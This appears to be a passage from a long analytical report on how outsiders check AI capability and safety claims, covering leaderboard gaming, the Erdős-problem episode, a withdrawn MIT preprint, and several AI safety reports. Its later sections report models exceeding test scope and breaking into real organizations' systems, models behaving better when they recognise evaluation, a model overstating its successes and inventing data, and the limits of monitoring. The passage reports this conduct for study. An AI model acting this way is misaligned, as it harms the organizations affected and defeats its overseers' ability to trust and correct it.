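Arena also denied that private testing was an unstated policy open only to favoured companies. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier rules hadn't made this clear. Its operators had first responded that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Willison found this disappointing because it didn't address the paper's point. The rule can't stop a company from picking its best-scoring variant if the company sees the scores before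 deciding what to release.

A disagreement over open models, whose trained weights anyone can download, was mostly about definitions. The operators objected to a figure of 8.8% for these models, saying the true share was 40.9%. The paper attributes 8.9% of the site's data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models with public weights that are not fully open-source, for a total of 38.6%.

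The unequal distribution of data may matter more than the lucky scores. Google and OpenAI had each received roughly a fifth of all the Arena data, and companies could use the data they received for training. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The operators pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters.

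Arena has since changed some of its rules. It first promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, applies a similar rule to any model that a company tested anonymously before release. The score is preliminary until "enough" new votes arrive, but the rules don't include a number. A company that gives the public early access to a model on the site must also confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release.

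Votes cast after the company has made its choice aren't subject to the selection effect. If a model has 3,000 old votes and 3,000 new ones, and Arena counts them equally, the inflation falls by half. The new rules therefore deal fairly well with lucky scores, but not with unpublished ones. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every result permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow a company to test multiple variants and receive the results privately.

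### Critics: what they gain and what it costs

Keller Jordan never wrote up the badly tuned optimizer baseline described earlier because he expected that the field wouldn't value a paper about it. Later events partly contradict that expectation. Wen and colleagues' comparison of optimizers, including Sophia, the one in that dispute, appeared in September 2025, and ICLR, a leading conference, accepted it for 2026. Three of its four authors, David Hall, Tengyu Ma and Percy Liang, had also worked on *Sophia*, so they helped publish evidence that the comparisons in their own earlier paper, among others, had used a weak baseline.

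But that study was much bigger than a correction to one paper. The researchers tuned eleven optimizers separately in six settings and trained models of four sizes, using 128 of Google's AI chips. Jordan's finding took far less work and had been public since June 2024. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, another large critique, got into NeurIPS. Large conferences seem willing to reward a critique that changes the view of a whole field, but someone who correctly objects to a single paper may get only a few days of attention.

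Criticizing other researchers' work carries personal risks. Schaeffer and colleagues write that disputes on social media often turn into personal attacks, and that junior researchers who can't reproduce a famous lab's work may face unfair criticism themselves. Critics who try to publish can meet indifferent reviewers, or occasionally reviewers connected to the work they are criticizing. Andreas Kirsch, for example, sent a reproducibility study to a journal that explicitly invites them, and still had to argue hard against reviewers' lack of interest. The study found that most of the original paper's results held up but one method failed. Authors under criticism can also deny the problem and wait until people lose interest.

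A critic can also gain attention, an advantage over a rival, or a reputation for scepticism. Cohere competes with the companies it criticized, and GPTZero was promoting a product when it exposed the invented citations at NeurIPS. Jordan is the lead author of Muon, an optimizer that competes with Sophia. Such motives don't make a criticism wrong, and Jordan's was right. But competitors usually have less reason to look for faults in their own work. Papers had also claimed a twofold speedup for Muon, but Wen and colleagues measured about 1.3 times on small models and 1.1 times on larger ones.

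A reputation for scepticism creates a different bias. Someone known for debunking AI claims will please their followers by finding another fault, and probably gains less from reporting that a paper was right. None of the studies described here measured whether critical posts about AI research spread further than admiring ones, so the strength of this reward is unclear.

Jordan prefers speedruns to papers. A speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. varunneal, who works on these contests, quotes Jordan as saying, "I only trust speedruns." The contest changes the incentive because the baseline is the current record, and a competitor can win by tuning the old method better. The record has fallen from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes. Speedruns use small models, though, and Wen and colleagues found that an advantage at that size can shrink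 as models grow.

### Which errors these incentives leave in place

If critics respond to these rewards, they probably concentrate on famous claims that are easy to check. Three students could test the MIT paper over a weekend, and thousands of people already cared about the answer. An equally bad error in an obscure paper would bring a critic almost no attention, and most critics could not demonstrate an error if doing so took 128 chips. This is an inference from a handful of cases.

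Errors that a whole field shares should last longer than errors in one group's work, because researchers have much less reason to attack a rival's mistake when it makes their own results look good too. The researchers best able to notice that AdamW was badly tuned were those developing new optimizers, but many of them were using the same settings, so exposing the problem would have reduced their own reported gains.

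Critics are probably also more likely to challenge a score that is too high than one that is too low. They have plenty of reasons to attack a high score, but a low one mainly bothers the people who built the model. OpenAI audited SWE-bench tasks that its model kept failing and found faulty tests in many of them. An independent researcher would have had less to gain from showing that a company's model was better than its score.

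Researchers could test these predictions by checking a random sample of AI papers for serious errors and seeing which had already been pointed out in public. If the incentives work as described, the known errors should be mostly in well-known papers, while most errors in shared baselines and most unflattering mistakes should be previously unreported.

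## Whose criticism is believed?

Most people who read a critique of an AI claim never check it. Running the code takes time and following a proof takes training, so readers judge partly by who is speaking. Some critics have posted a demonstration that anyone can rerun, and some maintain the disputed records. Others have a professorship, a job at a famous lab or a large following.

These sources of authority differ in how well they indicate who is right. Others can publicly expose a faulty demonstration, as the target of one refutation did by finding a bug in the critics' attack code. Someone who keeps the records can say what is in them. Credentials show competence, usually in one field. An employer's name mostly indicates what the critic stands to gain, and a follower count measures only how many people the critic can reach.

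### Ten "open" problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a cash prize for the answer. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Each problem has a page that marks it as open or solved. At the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open.

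That autumn the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the open problems, and it found a paper containing the answer. Scientific American reports that Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI. Together they used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

The claim became stronger as OpenAI staff passed it on. According to eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), Sébastien Bubeck posted first, calling GPT-5 "superhuman at literature search" and writing that it had "solved" Erdős problem 339 by realizing that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. Sellke then described ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Readers who saw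 only Weil's post would have assumed that GPT-5 had produced ten new proofs.

Bloom replied on X that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) quotes Bloom's explanation that "open" on the website meant only that Bloom knew of no paper with a solution, and that GPT-5 had found papers Bloom didn't know about.

One post was enough because Weil's claim depended on what a label meant, and Bloom had applied that label. Anyone who doubted Bloom could look up the ten papers without rerunning GPT-5 or reading a proof. The reply was also more believable because it admitted something embarrassing, that the site's owner had missed ten published solutions. If OpenAI had posted ten new proofs, somebody would have had to read them, and Bloom's control of the list would have mattered much less.

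Executives at two of OpenAI's rivals then joined in. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote "this is embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a pun at OpenAI's expense. Neither remark added evidence, but Hassabis's comment appears in the reports by Nusca, eWeek, The Decoder and Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*. The famous critics probably helped to spread the correction. They were also right, so the episode can't show what happens when the person with the larger audience is wrong.

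Weil deleted the post, acknowledged the error and said it came from misreading Sellke's post. Bubeck, who had made a similar claim, also deleted that post and later apologized for the confusion, saying that "solved" had been tongue-in-cheek. The critic Gary Marcus, in *Erdosgate*, didn't believe that explanation. Bubeck's first post supports it, because Bubeck stated there that the solution was 20 years old. But the post also shows that Bubeck knew what the model had done before repeating the more ambiguous wording, as The Decoder pointed out.

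A month later, Sawhney and Sellke gave their own account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They listed the ten problems by number under the description "locating previously published solutions", which agrees with Bloom.

Some readers concluded much more than Bloom had said. In a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) took the episode as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". Olson also wrote that the model had presented answers from the internet as its own, but by Bloom's account the model had supplied references and OpenAI's staff had presented the results as new. A commenter on Marcus's post joked about discovering quantum mechanics with a single Google search, though Bloom had called the model's literature searching "useful and impressive enough".

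### What AI systems solved next

The correction established that ten problems already had published solutions, but it provided almost no evidence about whether a later model could solve an open problem. The table lists some of the claims that followed, most of which Quanta Magazine describes. The contest question comes from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), and the breakdown of the 353 problems comes from *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026).

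| Date | Problems | Claim | What checking showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Ten | GPT-5 solved them | All ten had published solutions |
| December 2025 | 333 | GPT-5.2 solved it | Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper |
| January 2026 | 397 | GPT-5.2 Pro proved it | It was a question from a 2012 Chinese contest |
| January 2026 | 728 | GPT-5.2 Pro and a second AI system, Aristotle, solved it | Lean accepted the proof, and nobody found an earlier one |
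| January 2026 | 13 of 700 | Google DeepMind solved some and found old solutions to the rest | Four or five were new |
| May 2026 | 9 of 353 | A Google DeepMind agent resolved them | The nine results covered seven problems, two of which remain open |
| May 2026 | 90 | An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture | Nine mathematicians published a verified version of the proof |

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two AI enthusiasts in their early twenties, made the claims about 333 and 728. Barreto posted the first on Christmas morning, and within hours another user of the site pointed to Erdős's own paper. Barreto admitted that he had "fallen for this twice now" and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully. Their proof of 728 followed ten days later. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier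 solution found. For a while, people on the site wrongly believed that the proof had used a human's observation. Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, vouched that it hadn't, which helped settle the question.

Google DeepMind's two claims were harder to score. Quanta Magazine counts four new solutions and nine old ones among the 13, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five and eight. It also warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include solutions found in the existing literature and the 700 were only labelled open on Bloom's site. In the May study, the agent worked on formal statements, and one problem can have several. Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of the problems unambiguously resolved. Whether a fifth was resolved depended on how "density" was interpreted.

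The result on problem 90 was of a different order. The problem asks how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when you place *n* points on a plane. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found an arrangement with about

*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least

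*n*^(1 + *δ*)

pairs, for some fixed *δ* greater than zero. Any such *δ* refutes the conjecture, however small. The verified proof in Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, gives a value of about 6 × 10^−38. Will Sawin, one of the nine, later raised it to 0.014.

This time outside mathematicians, including Bloom, had checked the proof before the announcement. Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new. Because Bloom had publicly rejected OpenAI's previous claim, this was better evidence than praise from someone who admires every AI result. OpenAI hosted the companion paper on its site, but the proof was public, so other experts could check it too.

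Bloom has also said many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom make an exception for problems 90, 146 and 183, which they call a "watershed moment". To measure progress more fairly, Bloom then chose 68 hard problems that were still open in August 2026. The researchers gave each of five models one attempt per problem and a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others none. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 as solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts.

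By January 2026, at least one claim like Weil's had held up, so it would have been a mistake to decide in October 2025 that such claims are always false. But the claims about problems 333 and 397 did not hold up. The useful, narrower lesson was that a problem listed as "open" on a website may already have been solved, so a claim of novelty needs a literature search. Even after a search, novelty can be hard to judge, since a model may combine known techniques in a way that nobody had written down.

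The ability that people mocked, finding forgotten papers, also turned out to be valuable. According to Scientific American, AI tools had helped to reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved by February 2026, mostly by finding such papers.

### A preprint that outsiders couldn't check

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released the preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order. Those with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The preprint didn't name the company, and outsiders couldn't see the data.

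The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, who had won a Nobel prize that October, and David Autor, a leading authority on technology and work, both praised the paper. Autor told the Wall Street Journal he was "floored" by it. Their opinion was relevant because they could judge whether the study's design would support its conclusions. But that judgement assumed the experiment had taken place, and expertise in economics is not much help in deciding whether a materials laboratory could have produced such results.

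The doubts that led to action came from a computer scientist with experience in materials science. The Journal later reported that this person, whom it didn't name, approached Acemoglu and Autor privately in January 2025 and asked how the tool worked and how an unfamiliar laboratory had made such large gains. The economists couldn't resolve the questions and took them to MIT, which began a confidential review.

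On 16 May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", and Acemoglu and Autor publicly disowned the paper. MIT asked arXiv to mark the preprint as withdrawn, since its author had not done so, and asked the journal considering the paper to stop. It also said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. It didn't publish the review's findings, citing student privacy.

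Bloom corrected Weil's claim almost immediately, but this correction took six months, mostly because people had less they could check. A sceptical reader of the preprint could say that the results looked implausible, but had no duplicated exam question or 1977 paper to show anyone. That reader needed people with enough standing to start an inquiry, and the only two obvious candidates had already endorsed the work.

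MIT's statement then settled the question for most readers, although it contained no evidence they could examine. They still had good reasons to believe it. The university could question the student and ask for records, and it had nothing to gain from announcing that a celebrated paper by one of its own students was unreliable. Acemoglu and Autor were reversing their own published praise. People rarely make statements against their own interest without strong grounds, so a speaker's interest can be more informative than their rank.

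### Popularity contests

Schaeffer and colleagues warn that disputes on social media can become popularity contests in which unvetted accusations damage researchers whose work is sound. They think uncertainty about which results are reliable hurts early-career researchers most, since a doctoral student is less able than a senior researcher to recognize an unreliable result and may waste time building on it.

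Unknown people have also won these disputes by showing their work. Three undergraduates discredited the preprint about GPT-4 and MIT's exams. A user corrected Barreto on Christmas Day with only a reference. In November 2025 Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service support and never finished a master's degree in mathematics, posted an argument on Bloom's site. Terence Tao thought it contained a flaw, but after a quick exchange in the comments he conceded that van Doorn was right.

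These examples show that an unknown critic can win, but not how often, since there is little record of correct critics who were ignored. Bloom's site is also unusually favourable to such critics because comments appear beside the problem, most readers know some mathematics, and a proof or a reference can end the argument. A dispute on X about whether a benchmark measures reasoning has none of these advantages.

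Experiments on peer review suggest that an author's name affects how people judge the same work. In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent the same finance paper to several hundred reviewers. Of those shown only the name of Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those shown only his little-known co-author's name and 48% of those shown no name. Applying these findings to online critics is an extrapolation, because the studies are about authors.

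*Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) found a smaller effect in computer science. Each paper submitted to a data-mining conference had two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for famous authors and 2.10 for authors at top companies, which would raise a 25% chance to 35% and 41%, respectively. If readers treat critics the same way, a correct objection from a student will persuade fewer people than the same objection from a researcher at Google.

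Readers can't ignore reputation altogether, because they don't have time to examine everything. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post 100- to 200-page papers that an AI has written and checked and no human has read. Price says he can't verify the proofs he gets from language models, and he relies on Barreto to find mathematicians who will.

A critic's record on similar questions is probably a better guide than fame. On Bloom's site, a user called KoishiChan had often found earlier solutions to problems that people claimed AI had solved. When KoishiChan found none for problem 728, others took this as evidence that the proof was new. Suppose that half of such claims have an earlier solution, and that a good searcher finds four out of five of those solutions. A failed search then lowers the chance that one exists from 50% to 17%, whatever the searcher's real name or job. Critics of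 AI papers and company announcements rarely have a record like this, because their objections are scattered across platforms and nobody tracks how often they are right.

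## Can outsiders check safety claims as well as capability claims?

Bloom could correct OpenAI in a single post because anyone could read the ten published solutions. Outsiders can rarely do the same with safety claims, because companies withhold much of the evidence and the claims are harder to test. One valid proof is enough to show that a model can prove a theorem, but a model that has behaved well in every test so far might still do something dangerous in the next run.

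In principle, it is easier to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, since one well-documented incident is enough. But the details of an incident can help attackers or reveal who the victims were, so companies often leave them out. Public statements about safety can therefore be too alarming or too reassuring, and outsiders often lack the evidence to tell which.

### A privacy claim with no definition of privacy

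Nobody can test a safety claim until its authors say what would count as failure. The inventors of InstaHide, a 2020 method for disguising training images, wanted organizations such as hospitals to be able to train a shared model without revealing their patients' data. The method blends *k* images pixel by pixel and then flips signs at random:

encoded pixel = ± (λ₁*x*₁ + λ₂*x*₂ + … + λ*ₖxₖ*)

The weights λ add up to 1, and a coin toss decides the sign of each pixel. One blend reveals little, because many combinations of images could have produced it. But each private image goes into many blends during training, so an attacker who works out which blends share an image has many equations with the same unknown. The coin tosses don't prevent this, because the attacker can ignore the signs.

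Carlini, Deng and colleagues recovered recognizable copies of the private images this way in *An Attack on InstaHide* (2020), and also gave formal definitions of privacy. In a standard one, an attacker names two datasets, receives the encoded version of one, and guesses which it was. The encoding is private if no practical attacker can guess correctly noticeably more than 50% of the time. Preventing an attacker from recovering whole images is a much weaker requirement. A later version of the paper, *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020), calls it "arguably the weakest form of privacy that could be expected".

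The attack went online on 10 November 2020. InstaHide then won second place in the Bell Labs Prize. Carlini (2020) called the award "a grave error" in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*, and complained that InstaHide's inventors had never defined privacy, so nothing could count as breaking it. On 22 December, six weeks after the attack, Princeton's engineering school celebrated the prize with an article, *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team* (Schultz, 2020), which described InstaHide as a method that may let computers learn from people's data without compromising their privacy.

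If inventors don't define privacy, they can answer any attack by saying that they never promised to prevent it. Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a goal so modest that any private method should meet it. Critics of other safety claims may not find a minimum standard this obvious.

Claims about the risks of AI models are also often hard for outsiders to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is clearly structured, and its section on misalignment, meaning models acting on goals their developers didn't intend, sets out eight main claims. But it states them in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose one reader takes a low risk to mean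 a 1% chance of catastrophe in a year, and another takes it to mean 10%. A year without a catastrophe would be 99% likely on the first reading and 90% likely on the second, so it would favour the first by only 1.1 to 1.

### What quiet tests can rule out

Testing can put an upper bound on how often a dangerous behaviour occurs. If it occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance that it appears in none of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so statisticians use 3 ÷ *n* as the highest plausible rate after *n* tests without the behaviour.

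If the model detects that it is being tested in a share *q* of tests and behaves better as a result, the highest plausible rate rises to about 3 ÷ (*n* × (1 − *q*)).

| Quiet tests | Highest plausible rate | Incidents per million uses at that rate | The same, if the model recognizes 90% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 300 |

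If the model recognizes every test, quiet results reveal nothing about how it behaves in real use.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported on a security test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. One such run would have been enough to show that the model could do this, but the count across all 43 runs also lets readers estimate how often it happened under those conditions (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%).

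XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that the two organizations disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have been more aware of being evaluated. A reader who sees only the better scores can't tell which explanation is right.

Searching records of past runs has a related weakness, because the search may miss some of them. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates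 advanced AI models.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the July search, but finding four out of four is weak evidence of how many incidents a scan would miss. A scan that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The staff running Anthropic's scan also knew what the four incidents looked like.

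### Chimpanzees and scheming

Some alarming claims are about scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared research on scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. This criticism came from people at AISI, an institute that takes the risk seriously.

In the ape studies, a chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and then "bird" when she saw a swan. Admirers thought she had invented a word, but sceptics replied that she might have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who led a project with another chimpanzee, Nim, later studied video recordings and concluded that Nim had mostly been imitating his teachers or responding to their prompts.

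Summerfield and colleagues see three of the same faults in research on scheming. Researchers are too quick to attribute human traits to the system and rely too much on anecdotes and descriptions. They also lack a strong theory of what scheming is, and so of what evidence would count for or against it.

The objection to anecdotes is partly statistical. Suppose a model with no hidden goals writes something that looks deceptive by chance in one run out of 1,000. A researcher who reads 5,000 runs will have about five striking examples to publish. To judge those examples, readers need to know the total number of runs and how often similar text appears in runs where the model had no reason to deceive anyone.

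Defenders of the research can fairly reply that one genuine example is enough to prove a claim that a model can behave in a certain way, and that early warnings are often claims of this kind. The comparison with apes also understates what AI researchers can do. Nobody could raise Nim again with one thing changed, but anyone with access to a model can run it thousands of times and change a single sentence of its instructions. The objection about theory is harder to answer, because more runs don't show whether a behaviour reflects a goal, a misunderstanding, or an imitation of something in the training data.

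Some later research is closer to what Summerfield and colleagues wanted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on how models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour and how the risk of scheming changes during training. These questions are about causes, so answering them requires comparisons. AISI's own report on Mythos 5 included a count of runs as well as a story.

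### An espionage report without technical evidence

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying operation. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group reportedly targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a few of them, with Claude doing 80–90% of the work.

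Security researchers complained within days that they couldn't check any of this. Reports about hacking campaigns usually list "indicators of compromise", such as the internet addresses the attackers used or the digital fingerprints of their files. Other organizations can search their own records for these, both to protect themselves and to test the report. Anthropic's report had no such list and didn't name the victims. Outsiders also couldn't work out how Anthropic had arrived at 80–90%. Some critics suspected marketing, since the story made Claude look powerful and Anthropic vigilant.

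Anthropic may have had good reasons to leave things out. Victims often want to stay anonymous, and attackers who learn how a company caught them can adapt. The report did include the unflattering detail that Claude often overstated its successes and made up data. The day after the announcement, Anthropic also corrected an error in its blog post, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

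Evidence from 2026 supports part of the claim. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The fourth incident that Anthropic found involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, two months after the espionage report. These incidents show that AI systems can break into real organizations, but they don't confirm who was behind the 2025 campaign, how many organizations it targeted, or how much of the work Claude did. On those points, the critics were right that Anthropic had asked readers to take its word.

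### METR's review of a reassuring claim

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read Anthropic's internal version of the report, including examples that are not in the public version.

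Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

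If a model is judged safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that judgment has to be revisited whenever a more capable model arrives. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the warning that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

The finding about monitoring implies that an outsider who read every published page would have trusted the monitoring too much. This is one case, and withheld evidence could also be more reassuring than what a company publishes. But companies choose what to withhold, so readers shouldn't assume that the withheld evidence resembles the published evidence.

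The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) largely agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered a February report, concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated R&D was "very low".

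### A cryptographic warning with no algorithm

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). According to the companies, the weaknesses are real and have always existed in the underlying mathematics, but they "aren't an immediate threat to the public". The companies have not named any algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

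Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named both targets. They were a digital signature scheme called HAWK and a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, so outside cryptographers knew exactly what to examine. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

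How easily others can confirm an attack depends on its type. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can check a full attack by running the code on a weaker version of the scheme to see whether it recovers the secret keys. An attack that only speeds up code-breaking somewhat is much harder to confirm, because even the faster version may take too long to run. Experts then have to check the mathematics or, if there is a formal proof, the statement it proves.

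If the December weaknesses allowed practical attacks, the companies could demonstrate them without revealing the method. A cryptographer could publish a new public key, and the companies could reply with the matching private key. If the weaknesses only make an attack easier but still impractical, the companies can't demonstrate it this way, and outsiders would need to see the argument itself.

For now, only people who have seen the details can confirm the discoveries. The companies told the US government first, and by 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), had referred to them publicly. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The companies also moved their own switch to newer, quantum-resistant cryptography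 from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expense they would have little reason to take on for a false claim. This evidence makes it very likely that the weaknesses exist.

The claim that the discoveries pose no immediate threat has less support. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that a separate NSA notice called them "a significant threat", while the three bodies' joint notice found no immediate and widespread one. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two. They may not conflict, since a spy agency can store encrypted messages today and read them years later, which would be a serious but not immediate threat. But nobody outside the small group with access can judge how long a period "immediate" covers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate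 threat’* (2026) read the companies' statement as strongly suggesting that no cryptographic catastrophe was imminent, which is a fair reading but adds no evidence.

Withholding the details was probably right, because publishing them could help attackers before organizations have switched, but it delays public checking.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies can show outside evaluators evidence that they can't publish. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions of sensitive information.

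A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire as the four organizations that would work inside the company. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

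Delaying publication can be reasonable when a report describes a weakness that someone could exploit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. People who report security bugs give software companies similar time. But a delay also lets a company release a model and attract attention first, so the criticism arrives as late as most retractions do.

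Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets.

OpenAI's arrangement also gives less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he pledged employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who say the programme falls far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge but praises the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI didn't have to let them in.

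Access doesn't make an evaluator independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke its access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't ask them to leave.

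Paying for this work creates another conflict of interest. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture's business includes helping clients adopt AI, so it may have an incentive not to alarm them.

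Readers need evaluators who will both notice a danger and report it. If an evaluator notices a real danger with probability *a* and publishes a clear warning about it with probability *b*, the chance of a warning is

*a* × *b*

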